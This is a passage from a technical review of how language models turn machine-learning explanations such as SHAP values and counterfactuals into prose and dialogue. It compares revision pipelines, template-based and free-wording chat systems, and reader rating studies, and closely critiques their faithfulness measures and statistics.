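| Evaluator | 99.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 3 |
| Evaluator and critic | 96.0 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 9 |
| Evaluator, critic and coherence agent | 86.0 | 98.0 | 99.8 | 28 |

The simplest version, which has no critic, produced the fall from 30 unfaithful texts to 3. The coherence agent's effect is therefore the difference between the last two rows, 9 unfaithful texts against 28. Replacing the critic with a simple program that needs no language model gave similar results, 8 against 25.

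Some of the corrected errors were plausible but false claims. One original text described a student's lack of family support as a disadvantage, although SHAP showed that it had helped. According to He and Martens, revision largely fixed errors of this kind. A narrator can usually report a surprising effect once it is told exactly which effect is wrong in the text, though here a newer model was correcting an older model's text.

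Adding a critic made the results worse, partly because the critic's instructions could be too narrow. In one narrative, the four features were in the right order, but the sentence about the least important one began with "most critically". The critic told the narrator to reorder the sentences and change nothing else. Since the order was already right, the narrator left the text as it was.

Without a critic, Claude was free to change the wording. A football narrative had described one effect as slight and the next as minor, which left their order unclear. Claude's revision called possession the "second most impactful" factor, attempts on goal the "third most important feature" and fouls "the fourth factor". This is clearer, but it reads more like a template. Part of the best accuracy score may therefore have come from changes that made the text less fluent, but nobody measured fluency.

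### How advice on flow caused errors

One German Credit narrative described a favourable checking account, then an unfavourable instalment plan, then a favourable employment record. The coherence agent advised putting all the favourable factors together. This order would read more smoothly, but it would also suggest that the employment record mattered more than the instalment plan, which contradicts the SHAP table.

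He and Martens report that the coherence agent could also suggest reversing an effect to match common sense, although their printed example shows regrouping. Their figures suggest that reversals were much rarer than regrouping. The 100 narratives contain 400 ranks and 400 directions. Adding the coherence agent to the evaluator and critic raised the number of wrong ranks from 16 to 56 and wrong directions from about 3 to 8.

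Other suggestions were harmless or made the text more accurate. The agent replaced "However" with "In addition" between two unfavourable factors. It also deleted "slightly" from a sentence about the most influential factor, which removed a misleading hint about its rank.

One of the agent's suggestions turned a guess into a statement of fact about the predictor. A narrative had speculated that a student's perfect attendance "may signal other unmeasured factors", and the agent simplified this to "The model associates zero absences with other unmeasured risk factors". The evaluator cannot detect this problem because the ranks, directions and values stay the same.

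### Is fluency to blame?

He and Martens conclude that the coherence agent generally improves the language but "inevitably harms" faithfulness. Their experiment does not show that the harm is inevitable. They judged coherence by reading a sample of the agent's suggestions, because perplexity had proved uninformative and they considered LLM judges too sensitive to the prompt. They therefore quantified the loss of accuracy but not the gain in coherence. The texts may have traded accuracy for coherence, or they may have become less accurate without reading much better.

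Adding the coherence agent also increased the number of rewrites. The loop otherwise stopped revising a narrative as soon as the evaluator found no errors, but with the agent every narrative went through both rewrites, including the 70 or so that were faithful from the start. Each rewrite can introduce errors. Among the 20 stroke narratives, the number of unfaithful texts fell from 7 to 3 after the first rewrite and then rose to 9 after the second. To separate the effect of the extra rewrites from that of the advice on flow, researchers would need a control in which the narrator rewrites faithful texts the same number of times without the advice.

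The order of the steps probably added to the damage. The narrator received the last advice on flow together with the last corrections, so no later step could correct errors that this advice introduced. Polishing the text first and correcting it afterwards might avoid many of these errors, but He and Martens did not test that order.

Many of the rank errors may also matter little to readers. The evaluator usually infers a feature's rank from its place in the text, so grouping favourable features can count as several errors. An applicant who reads about the account balance before the loan length is only slightly misinformed, but one who is wrongly told that savings would help may act on it.

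The same evaluator guides the revision and gives the final score, so an error it misses stays in the text and isn't counted. He and Martens leave missed errors out of their analysis, partly because Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues' validation had found none. That validation was the easy test with shuffled SHAP tables, so the true number of unfaithful texts could be higher than three. It could also be lower, because the evaluator raises false alarms.

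### Other models and the majority vote

The coherence agent had the same effect with all five models. To reduce false alarms, He and Martens also had all five extract the information from each narrative and used the majority's answer. These are the numbers of unfaithful narratives left out of 100:

| Model | Evaluator | Evaluator and critic | With coherence agent | Evaluator and critic, by vote | With coherence agent, by vote |
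|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 28 | 6 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 25 | 7 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 | 21 | 9 | 23 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 47 | 3 | 40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 28 | 7 | 26 |

Adding the coherence agent to the critic at least doubled the number of unfaithful texts in every case, with or without the vote. Claude and GPT-5 could revise the text from a list of errors alone, presumably because they looked up the right answers in the SHAP table. The other three models did better when the critic stated each correction.

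The vote helped most models but made DeepSeek's results worse, because DeepSeek was the best extractor and the others could outvote it. With Claude as narrator, 18 false alarms remained across all versions of the system. DeepSeek had extracted the right information in 13 of them, and in four all five models were wrong. The cause was often vague wording such as "slightly" and "minor". If five language models can't tell which of two features a text ranks higher, many readers probably can't either, so some of these false alarms reflect a real fault in the writing.

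Most models' accuracy levelled off after two rewrites. Longer explanations were harder to correct. With eight features, GPT-5's rank accuracy after revision was 82.9%, compared with 96.8% with four, although it still got 99.1% of directions right. Good first drafts helped more than extra rounds of revision. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp wrote its own drafts and revised them without the coherence agent, all 100 narratives were faithful, after He and Martens dismissed one false alarm by hand.

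### Simplifying in stages

A system can also divide the work between several agents without a correction step. *MAINLE* (Serafim, Férrer Filho and colleagues, 2025) describes four agents that work in sequence. The first collects the details of the case, and the second uses an explainer called LORE to build a small decision tree that imitates the predictor on similar cases. The third puts the tree's logic into words, and the fourth simplifies the text and answers questions about it.

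Twenty-five people rated the text before and after the last step. On a scale from 1 to 5, simplicity rose from 2.8 to 4.4 and conciseness from 3.0 to 3.9, while completeness fell from 3.4 to 3.1. The drop in completeness could be due to chance, since ten people rated the detailed version more complete, nine rated the simplified version more complete, and six saw no difference.

The simplified texts lose information. In an example about classifying irises, "greater than 6.96" became "high". A loan applicant told only that their debt is "high" would not learn how much to repay. In another example, a user asked how the system would classify the flower if one measurement were low. The system replied that it could be either of the other two species, depending on the remaining values. Rerunning the predictor would have given a definite answer.

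Serafim and colleagues leave the effect of simplification on faithfulness to future work. They asked four language models to judge completeness, but the results were inconsistent. GPT-4o gave the simplified texts higher scores on average but chose the detailed text in 22 of 25 direct comparisons. Gemini 2.0 scored the detailed texts higher but chose the simplified one 20 times.

### Text and numbers written by a program

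A program that writes the whole text using fixed rules cannot add invented details. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) uses this approach to explain image classifiers. It divides an image into shapes, computes a Shapley value for each and adds up the values for each kind of shape. The rules then turn the totals into a sentence. For totals of 0.42, 0.18 and 0.09, the sentence attributes the prediction mainly to "a large complex structure, a medium rectangular structure, and a small circular structure".

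This is faithful to the explainer, but it is stiff and gives the reader little to use. A doctor looking at a scan would want to know what the large structure is. The sentence also doesn't show that the first kind of shape contributed more than four times as much as the third.

As a compromise, the narrator could write the prose and a program could insert the numbers. However, Van den Bulck and colleagues' narrators made fewer mistakes with values than with directions or ranks, so this would prevent the rarest type of error. To rule out the false statement about savings, the program would also have to supply the word "lowered". The narrator would then write little besides the linking words and added reasons, which can also mislead.

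### Retrieved medical sources

*NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explains predictions of whether patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. Python code writes the passages about the SHAP values. The system then retrieves the patient's notes, entries from the medical vocabulary SNOMED CT and a hand-made list of clinical thresholds, and a language model combines everything into an account for clinicians.

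The narratives mentioned features that carried 94.2% of the relevant SHAP weight, calculated by formula. On a stricter count, they gave the correct name, value and direction for 71.8% of the required features. The 94.2% figure excludes a block of numbers derived from SNOMED CT that the predictor uses but that nobody can put into words, so a narrative could score 100% and still omit part of what drove the prediction.

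An LLM judge scored the narratives at 0.793 for "sensemaking" and the SHAP values written out as text at 0.270. No clinicians took part. The definition of sensemaking includes building an interpretive narrative, so a list was bound to score badly. The same judge scored the narratives at 0.761 for faithfulness and the SHAP text at 0.753. A list of SHAP values contains no invented causes and should score close to 1, so the judge was probably measuring something other than faithfulness. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that variation in the SHAP values between runs may have lowered the list's score. All 30 narratives came from one fixed set of inputs, so the results show how repeatable the scores are but little about other patients.

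Retrieval did not stop the language model from adding outside information. A smaller model the researchers also tested sometimes wrote that the patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs, when the data showed otherwise.

Tailoring the narrative to its readers creates another problem. In the printed example, it attributes the patient's low oxygen to a probable build-up of fluid in the lungs. This may help a clinician, but it explains the patient's condition rather than the prediction. The prompt also forbids any mention of SHAP or the predictor's internal workings, so the reader cannot easily tell which reasons came from the predictor.

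### Training the narrator

Checking and rewriting every letter requires several calls to a language model. Training a narrator that makes fewer errors could be cheaper, especially if it is small enough to run on the bank's own computers.

In *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation*, Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues (2025) trained small models on texts from a larger one. A very small model writes three drafts explaining a counterfactual, and a second model merges them. On census income data, the share of fully correct outputs rose from 48.5% for the first model alone to 98.0% for the pair. On Titanic passenger data, it rose only from 74% to 78%.

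The larger gain may not be due to the merging step. The second model has six times as many parameters as the first, and after training it reached 98.8% on the census data by itself. On the Titanic data it reached only 62.5% by itself, so the drafts did help there.

These scores also come from a list rather than from the prose. The model lists the changed features alongside its narrative, and Giorgi and colleagues check the list, assuming that errors in one will show up in the other. In their example, the second model correctly removed a draft's claim about age, which had not changed, but then added that being married and having a white-collar job had a stronger effect together. The counterfactual does not show this, and the list cannot record such a claim.

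The merged texts seemed as readable as the large model's. Fifteen people gave both 4.4 out of 5 for overall clarity and coherence, and the merged texts took 62% less energy to produce. Without merging, the first model's texts scored 3.0.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that meet some target, can change the style of an explanation as a side effect. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) trained a language model to read a US mortgage application, reason about it, write an explanation and then decide. After initial training on examples from GPT-5, the first stage of reinforcement learning rewarded only decisions that matched the lender's. Compared with the untrained model, accuracy on messages to applicants rose from 63% to 84%, but the texts became less polite and harder to read, moving from a US school grade of 6.9 to 9.4.

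A second stage trained a separate set of parameters to write simply and politely. The reading level fell to grade 6.0, politeness returned to its original level and accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.5%. Cheng and colleagues describe the decisions as essentially unchanged, but their figures for precision and recall imply that the share of the lender's refusals that the model also refused fell from about 69% to about 39%. The model approved more of the applications that the lender had approved, which kept the overall accuracy almost the same.

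This probably happens because the model writes the explanation before it decides, so an encouraging message makes approval more likely. When the same model wrote explanations for loan officers, the balance between approvals and refusals hardly changed. A bank can avoid this problem by using separate systems to predict risk and write explanations, because rewording a letter then cannot change the predicted risk.

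Neither stage rewarded or measured faithfulness. A correct decision can follow an explanation that did not influence it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* proposes a more direct reward. The method edits one factor in a prompt and checks whether the model's decision changes. If it does, the model earns a reward for mentioning the factor in its explanation. If it doesn't, the model earns a reward for leaving the factor out. The reward depends only on whether the factor is mentioned, so a model could earn it by mentioning savings while getting the direction of their effect wrong. The reward also doesn't encourage readable prose.

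*RewardExplainer* (2026) also tests the direction of a claimed effect. It explains reward models, which score chatbots' answers during training. If an explanation describes a behaviour as raising the score, adding that behaviour to an answer should raise the score and removing it should lower the score. Training then rewards explanations that pass this test. For a loan letter, the equivalent would be to rerun the predictor with a shorter loan, which would also test the letter's advice. But this kind of training would not directly discourage the remark that 48 months is a long time to keep up repayments, because no prediction about the score follows from it.

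## Dialogue systems: fixed templates or free wording

A bank that sends a letter has to guess what the applicant wants to know, whereas in a conversation the applicant can ask. But the system then has to work out what the question means, and if it misunderstands, its answer can match the explainer's output exactly and still not help the applicant.

### What conversation adds

*Tell me more* (2024), which proposes a framework for explanatory dialogues, describes follow-ups that complement, replace or validate an explanation. An applicant who hears that the 48-month term was the main problem might ask what else counted against them. If they don't understand the SHAP values, they might instead ask what they could change, which calls for a counterfactual. Or they might doubt the answer and want evidence.

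People also refer back to earlier turns. The question "And for 36 months?" leaves out the applicant, the feature and the prediction, so the system has to recover all three from the conversation. Mathur and Desai treat the tone of a reply and its place in the dialogue as part of the explanation.

A system can also explain a decision in stages, starting with the main reason and adding detail on request. This allows more detail than a letter has room for, but how complete the explanation is depends on what the applicant asks. Someone who never asks about savings may never learn that their lack of savings counted in their favour.

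Mindlin, Beer, Sieger and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond one-shot explanations*, reviewed 15 dialogue systems selected from 1,339 search results. The systems mostly answered "why" questions, and only a few adapted to the individual user. Twelve served people who work with a predictor's output, and three served people affected by it, such as refused loan applicants. The researchers ran their search in February 2023, so the review describes the field before general language models were widely used in it.

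### One question through TalkToModel

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) introduced a system that is a common point of comparison for later designs. The loan applicant might ask it, "What would my risk have been with a 24-month loan?"

1. A language model called T5 translates the question into a formal query. In simplified notation, this might be `filter applicant 17, change loan_length to 24, likelihood`.
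2. A program runs the query. It selects the applicant's data, replaces 48 months with 24 and reruns the predictor, which returns 0.47.
3. A template states the result: "With loan length set to 24 months, the predicted risk of default is 0.47."

T5 does not write any of the answer, so it cannot misreport the number. For follow-ups, the query language has operations that retrieve the last filter or calculation. If the applicant asks "And for 36 months?", T5 has to write a query that keeps the same applicant and replaces 24 with 36.

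When a user asks why the predictor made a decision, the system also chooses the explanation method. It runs SHAP and several versions of LIME, slightly alters the features that each ranks highest, and measures how much the prediction changes. It then reports the explanation whose top features changed the prediction most when altered, unless the user has asked for a particular method.

Templates can contain vague words too. In one printed answer, body mass index (BMI) has an average importance rank of 2.86 out of 8, and the template labels it "highly important". A fixed rule at least gives the same rank the same label every time.

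To test T5, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each of three data sets and had online workers rephrase each question eight times. After they removed poor rewordings, T5 had to reproduce the correct query exactly:

| Data set | Questions | Correct (%) | Correct, familiar query structure (%) | Correct, new query structure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 200 | 63.5 | 74.6 | 44.6 |
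| COMPAS (reoffending) | 146 | 66.4 | 76.9 | 24.1 |
| Diabetes | 190 | 76.8 | 84.4 | 51.2 |

T5 therefore got more than a third of the loan questions wrong, which was still good for 2022. GPT-J, a larger model that learned the task from examples in its prompt, got at most 40% of the same questions right.

Users did much better than one would expect from these figures. In the main experiment, 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning answered ten questions about a diabetes predictor, half with TalkToModel and half with a dashboard of charts and menus. The healthcare workers answered 86% of the questions with TalkToModel, and 92% of those answers were correct. With the dashboard, they answered 75%, and 66% of those answers were correct. The machine-learning group made no mistakes with TalkToModel, but only 63% of their dashboard answers were correct.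 The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

Most of the study's questions were simple, while the parsing test included deliberately complicated ones. Users in the study could also rephrase a question that had failed. The dashboard was also a weak baseline for some questions. Finding the most important features for one patient took several steps on the dashboard, and two questions of this kind caused almost half of the healthcare workers' errors with it.

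### A faithful answer to the wrong question

A template prevents errors only in the last step, when the result is put into words. If the applicant asks whether a savings account would have helped, T5 might generate a query for the importance of savings instead of one that changes the savings category and reruns the predictor. The template would then correctly report the SHAP value of −0.03, which does not answer the applicant's counterfactual question.

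Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SimXAI*, report a failure of this kind. A user asked TalkToModel what would happen if a patient's glucose was 50, and it answered that the patient would probably not have diabetes. The user then asked, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel left glucose at 50, set BMI to 105 and predicted diabetes. The user had meant glucose, and setting that to 105 would have left the prediction the same.

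The answer included the words "glucose is set to 50.0 and bmi is set to 105.0", so an attentive user could have spotted the mistake. Repeating the conditions makes a template sound stiff, but it shows the user which question the system answered. A smoother reply, such as "Yes, diabetes is now likely", would have hidden the error.

Applicants who write to the bank in a language other than English probably face a greater risk of irrelevant answers, even if every template is correct. Wang, Anikina and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Datasets for Custom Input Extraction and Explanation Requests Parsing*, describe methods for recognising users' requests as precise and reliable in English but hard to extend to other languages.

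SimXAI replaces TalkToModel's question recognition and templates with a single language model, which calls functions to obtain predictions and explanations and then words the answer itself. Nguyen and colleagues had 30 laypeople use both systems with the same diabetes predictor and explainers. Participants answered 59.0% of questions correctly with TalkToModel and 92.1% with SimXAI, excluding questions they marked as unanswerable. They also needed fewer turns with SimXAI, and 80% preferred it.

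TalkToModel's 59% is far below the 92% that healthcare workers had achieved with it. The later study used laypeople and deliberately included questions that relied on earlier turns, which TalkToModel handles poorly. Many of the questions also asked for facts such as the largest recorded value of a feature. The result shows that people could get information from SimXAI more easily, but it is weaker evidence of how well they understood the predictor.

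More importantly, SimXAI both recognised questions better and worded its answers freely, so the gain in the experiment could have come entirely from better recognition. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a third version that interprets questions with the new model but answers them with TalkToModel's templates. Feustel and colleagues compared template answers with a language model's more directly, but they relied on readers' ratings.

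### More freedom for the language model

Other systems divide the work differently. Two systems from 2023 are called ConvXAI. Malandri and colleagues designed theirs to work with any explainer, while Shen and colleagues' supports scientific writing. In *LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024), a language model chooses the tools for explaining its own behaviour. *XAgent* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) keeps templates but uses Llama 2 to reword them. In *ECHO* (Vanbrabant, Eerlings and colleagues, 2025), the language model plans a whole investigation of the predictor. *Enhancing ML Model Interpretability* (Bokstaller, Altheimer and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot trained to discuss predictions of battery health.

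The table runs roughly from least to most freedom for the language model:

| System | Who picks the explanation | Who words the answer | Safeguards | What the developers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvXAI (Shen and colleagues) | Several models trained to recognise requests | Templates | Fixed wording | Users' understanding |
| TalkToModel | T5 writes a query; a program picks SHAP or LIME | Templates | Only valid queries can run | Parsing accuracy, user study |
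| LLMCheckup | The language model under examination | Templates, plus the model's own explanations | A program checks operations and case numbers | Parsing accuracy |
| XAgent | A classifier matches the question to a list | Llama 2 rewords a template | An instruction not to change the content | Nothing |
| SimXAI | A language model calls functions | The same model | It asks for missing details | Choice of function, faithfulness, use of context, user study |
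| ECHO | A language model plans; the user can edit the plan | The same model | The user can inspect each step | Three case studies |
| Battery chatbot | Nobody; it always uses SHAP | A specially trained Llama 2 | None | Perplexity, loss on separate test questions, 61 people's ratings |

LLMCheckup shows that question recognition can improve without free wording. The model picks an operation from a list, then receives two to seven worked examples of it before filling in the details. On 119 test questions, this raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 65% to 82%, and the best model reached 88%. However, these scores are sensitive to the output limit. Raising it from 10 to 20 tokens lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy from 85% to 71%.

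If the model outputs an operation that does not exist, LLMCheckup substitutes the one closest in meaning. This keeps the conversation going, but the user may get a well-worded answer to a different question from the one they asked. The templates cover only the tools' results. When a user asks for a reason in ordinary prose, the model writes its own explanation, and there is no explainer output to compare it with.

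XAgent handles uncertainty more cautiously. If its classifier's confidence is low, it shows the user the five most similar questions and asks which one they meant. This can be tiresome. In an example from the SimXAI paper, XAgent told a user they would not get a loan, and when the user asked "Why?", it replied that it was not sure it had understood. But the user at least knew the question had failed, which a TalkToModel user might not.

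XAgent fills in a template, then passes the text to Llama 2 with the instruction "Do not add or omit any information, only adapt the language". No later step checks whether the output follows this instruction. The rewording did not always improve the language. In one screenshot, Llama 2's output was a request for the user's sex, followed by the options and only then an instruction to choose from a list. For questions about terminology, Llama 2 answers from its own knowledge, and the developers say they prefer an inaccurate answer to none.

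### What free wording costs

SimXAI's developers, who include XAgent's, measured faithfulness by having people judge whether each answer preserved the function's output without adding unsupported claims. The judges rated 93.6% of answers about a sentiment classifier and 91.5% of answers about heart-rate predictions as faithful. These percentages correspond to 44 and 43 answers out of 47, although the paper gives the total number of test questions as 71.

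SimXAI chose the right function for 86% of single questions. If it also reported about 92.5% of the results faithfully, and the two kinds of error were independent, about 80% of its answers would be both relevant and faithful. The same model with templates could reach 86%. By this rough estimate, free wording would lower the share of good answers by about six percentage points, a much smaller loss than TalkToModel had from misunderstanding questions. SimXAI used a small model with eight billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably lose less.

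Nguyen and colleagues also tried to automate the check with an LLM judge, which agreed with the human verdicts on faithfulness about 90% of the time. Nearly all the answers were faithful, so a judge that approved every answer would have agreed more than 91% of the time. The 90% figure therefore does not show whether the judge can find unfaithful answers.

ECHO uses the language model for much more. GPT-4o mini can search the predictor's source code, write programs to examine its data and rerun it on new inputs. Three copies of the language model propose plans, and another call merges them into one for the user to approve or edit. In one example in the paper, about a patient's risk of heart disease, all three plans came with a plausible justification, but only one would have led to a correct answer. A doctor or patient who had to choose between them would have had little basis for doing so.

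The same case study shows why running a predictor is safer than having a language model read it. The heart-disease predictor was a decision tree, and ECHO had access to its full structure. Vanbrabant and colleagues report that ECHO still did not identify that raising the patient's blood pressure to 110 would change the prediction. The change appeared only when they asked about that value and ECHO reran the predictor.

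They also found that the same correct plan could produce a wrong answer on another run, and they suggest that users rerun ECHO until the answer is satisfactory. Nguyen and colleagues object that a plausible answer may well satisfy the user even if it is wrong. The case studies did not test whether users can catch such errors, because the researchers ran them without human intervention.

The battery chatbot uses only SHAP as its explainer, but it has the most freedom in what it adds. Bokstaller and colleagues designed it to add reasons by connecting SHAP values with knowledge about batteries. They trained Llama 2 first on documents about batteries and SHAP, then on a summary of the predictor's general behaviour, and finally on sample questions and answers. The model receives each new question together with the prediction and its SHAP values.

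Training lowered the model's perplexity on a text about batteries from 8.9 to 7.9. The drop does not show that the chatbot reports SHAP values correctly, and the researchers acknowledge that it sometimes made things up. The 61 survey participants rated the chatbot's explanations clearer than a SHAP chart or the untrained model's text. But everyone saw the three versions in the same order, with the trained chatbot last, and nobody checked the explanations for errors.

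In *RIXA*, Becker, Schwall and colleagues set the opposite goal for their chat-based dashboard, "Inform, don't Interpret": the system should supply facts and leave the conclusions to the user. Under this rule, a bank's chatbot could report that the low account balance raised the risk by 0.11, but not speculate about what a low balance reveals about a borrower.

Two systems also limit the model's freedom to supply facts. *Explainability Assistant* (2026), which explains predictions of energy use, uses a language model to turn each question into a structured function call. Its developers consider this more predictable than LLMCheckup's chain of prompts. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), the model interprets the question and selects from a fixed set of explanation methods but does not produce the values itself.

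*Explanation Navigator* also addresses users' tendency to read more into an explanation than it supports, which faithful wording cannot fix. A loan applicant might conclude from the SHAP value of 0.14 that a shorter loan would lower the risk by exactly that amount. In a conversation, unlike in a letter, the applicant may state this conclusion, and the system can then correct it.

### Errors that carry over between turns

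In the glucose example, part of the mistake occurred because TalkToModel kept a value from the previous turn that the user had meant to replace. Its look-back operations can also refer to earlier look-backs, so a wrong filter could remain through several follow-ups until the user restates the whole question.

Nguyen and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence on longer conversations. SimXAI chose the right function for 86% of single questions, 88% of questions in short exchanges and 92.5 to 96% of questions in dialogues of 12 to 24 turns. The researchers suggest that the extra context helps the model work out what users mean. However, there were only eight long dialogues, and GPT-5.1 wrote them.

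The test was also unlikely to detect errors that build up. For each question, SimXAI received the earlier conversation as GPT-5.1 had written it, so it never had to continue from its own mistakes. The score measured only the choice of function, so TalkToModel's answer about glucose would have passed, because it ran the right kind of calculation on the wrong feature.

If 92.5% of answers are faithful and errors are independent, a conversation with nine answers has about an even chance of containing at least one unfaithful answer. Free wording may then make further errors more likely, because the false answer stays in the conversation history. If a chatbot has wrongly told the applicant that having no savings raised the risk, the language model may rely on that statement when the applicant asks what to do next. TalkToModel uses earlier queries instead of earlier prose, so it cannot repeat a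 wording error this way. A bank that prefers free wording could get some of the same protection by giving the model the original SHAP table at every turn.

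## What readers say: rating studies

Feustel and colleagues changed only the answers, so their study tests the effect of free wording better than the comparison of SimXAI with TalkToModel, which could not isolate it. They took 20 excerpts from real conversations with an older template-based system and had a language model write a second answer to each question from the same explainer output. Readers rated both answers on several qualities, so the results can show whether a gain in one quality came with a loss in another.

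### Two answers to the same question

The conversations were about loan approvals and diabetes risk. Five excerpts used SHAP values, five counterfactuals, five similar past cases, and five "domain knowledge", a passage of text supporting or criticising the decision. Nine AI experts and 11 lay people from the researchers' networks saw the case, the conversation so far, the explainer's output and both answers side by side. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 for coherence (whether it fitted the dialogue and flowed logically), plausibility (whether it seemed believable), usefulness (whether it helped them understand the decision) and factual correctness (whether it was accurate and grounded in the supplied data).

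| Average rating | Experts, template | Experts, language model | Lay people, template | Lay people, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Factual correctness, SHAP only | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

The experts found the language model's answers more believable than the templates but less correct, so they could tell the two qualities apart. The lay people's ratings of correctness did not differ significantly between the model's answers and the templates (p = 0.42), although the paper's abstract says that they found the model's answers more accurate. For the three kinds of explanation other than SHAP, they rated the model's answers as more correct (about 3.95, against 3.48 for the templates), but for SHAP they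 rated them as less correct. They still preferred the model's answers about SHAP, and many raters mentioned tone, fluency and clarity as reasons for choosing an answer.

Much of the loss of accuracy came from a confusing input. The original system showed SHAP values in a bar chart with a reversed axis, so that positive bars pointed towards a good outcome. The prompt described this chart in words, but the model sometimes followed the usual convention and treated blue bars as negative. SHAP accounts for 20 of the experts' 125 ratings of the model's answers, and excluding those 20 reduces the drop in the experts' correctness ratings from 0.72 points to 0.44. A bank could avoid this mistake by giving the model a plain table of signed values.

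Some of the remaining loss came from counterfactuals, where the model occasionally dropped a necessary condition or added an assumption. There was no loss for domain knowledge, where the explainer's output was already prose.

The gain in coherence may be inflated too. Feustel and colleagues acknowledge that some templates were technical and poorly polished, so better-written ones might have narrowed the gap. The paper also names GPT-4.1 as the source of the competing answers in one place and GPT-4o in another, which makes the results hard to compare with other tests of either model.

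### Do raters agree on what is correct?

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement by comparing the disagreement among raters (*D*ₒ) with the disagreement that would result from matching their scores at random (*D*ₑ):

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For coherence, alpha was 0.47 among the experts and 0.49 among the lay people. For factual correctness, it was only 0.02 and 0.04. These figures use the three most consistent raters in each group, so agreement among all the raters was probably lower.

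Alpha can be low even when raters are not guessing. Suppose two raters score the same ten answers, and each gives nine 5s and one 4, but they give the 4 to different answers. They agree on eight of the ten answers, yet alpha is −0.06, because random matching would have produced about as much agreement. Something similar may have happened with domain knowledge, where the experts' average scores were above 4.5 and alpha was −0.20. For SHAP, where the experts found serious errors, alpha was 0.30. The lay people's averages were further from the top of the scale, so this effect is less likely to explain their low alpha.

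The templates copied the explainer's output, so the experts gave them about 4.5 for correctness for every kind of explanation. The lay people gave them only 3.17 for counterfactuals and for similar cases, but 3.91 for SHAP, where the template included phrases such as "as you can see in the graph". Feustel and colleagues suggest that the chart helped lay people check the answer. If so, the lay people's correctness scores partly measure how easily they could follow an answer.

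The sample was small, and only three experts and four lay people rated all 20 dialogues. The expert score of 2.35 for SHAP comes from four ratings of each of five answers. Technical faults hid the SHAP charts from some participants and lost some of the ratings, so the researchers brought in extra raters for particular kinds of explanation. The significance tests treat ratings as independent, although each person rated many answers. The SHAP result is large enough to take seriously, especially since the researchers identified the errors behind it, but the smaller differences in correctness are much less certain.

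### Surveys of convincing stories

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* reports four surveys about stories written by GPT-4. The SHAPstories explain SHAP values, and the CFstories explain counterfactuals for images.

| Respondents | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 82 lay people | Compare a CFstory with a story of their own | The CFstory was at least as convincing in 75.4% of cases |
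| 66 lay people | Judge SHAPstories without seeing the SHAP values | Convincing in 93.2% of cases |
| 36 data scientists | Judge SHAPstories alongside the SHAP values and chart | Convincing in 77.8% of cases |
| 68 lay people | Answer questions about credit decisions from a SHAPstory or a SHAP chart | More correct answers with stories on two of three factual questions |

In the surveys, 66 lay people and 36 data scientists judged whether the story gave "a convincing interpretation of the model's prediction". GPT-4 had been prompted to write a plausible, fluent story, so a high score mainly confirms that it followed the instruction. Only the data scientists saw the SHAP values, which let them check the direction of an effect. They were less easily convinced, but they also had more training, so the surveys cannot separate the effect of seeing the values from that of expertise. Five of them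 objected that the stories made assumptions that were not necessarily correct, and one described a story as "postulating beyond the facts".

One of the paper's own examples contains a mistake that a reader can miss. The story explaining why the predictor rejected a loan applicant says the applicant lives "in their own house", but the table of the applicant's details lists their housing as "rent". The paper describes the SHAPstories as understandable, natural and sufficiently detailed, and does not mention the error.

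The data scientists judged the stories more useful for other people than for themselves. 38.9% said the stories made them more confident in their own understanding of a prediction, but 91.7% expected the stories to do the same for a general audience.

For the CFstories, respondents first wrote two lines about why a classifier had mislabelled an image. In one image, the classifier had labelled a lighthouse as a missile, and blurring a cloud changed the label. GPT-4 suggested that the cloud looked like the trail of a launch, but the counterfactual shows only that the cloud mattered, so GPT-4 added that reason. Respondents then said whether their own story or GPT-4's was more convincing, or whether the two were similar.

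The paper counts "similar" as a success and compares the total of 75.4% with 50%, but random choice among the three options would produce 67%. For the lighthouse, the answers split exactly into thirds, and the paper still reports a statistically significant success. A fairer comparison leaves out the ties. Averaged over the six images, about 39% of respondents preferred GPT-4's story and 25% preferred their own, which is a real preference for the CFstories but a smaller one than the headline figure suggests. When GPT-4 wrote without the counterfactual, 66.8% of answers were "similar or better", so many readers were also content with stories written without an explainer. Respondents spent an average of five seconds judging a story and 68 seconds writing one.

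The survey of 68 lay people tested their understanding as well as their opinions. 83.8% picked the best one-sentence summary of a credit decision when given a story, compared with 33.8% when given a SHAP chart. 64.7% correctly judged how a change in two features would probably affect the decision with a story, and 48.5% with a chart. 67.6% identified the statement that matched the explanation with a story and 61.7% with a chart, a difference that could be due to chance.

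The first of these gaps is very large, but the task favoured the stories. GPT-4 was prompted to end each story with a summary, so respondents could look for the option that resembled the story's last lines. Every question also used a different applicant, so the cases shown with stories may have been easier. Still, the result shows that many people cannot work out the main point of a SHAP chart.

The same survey gives a reason to distrust what people say about their own understanding. When asked to compare the formats, 72.1% favoured the stories for speed. Yet they took 10.6% longer to answer with a story, though the difference was not significant.

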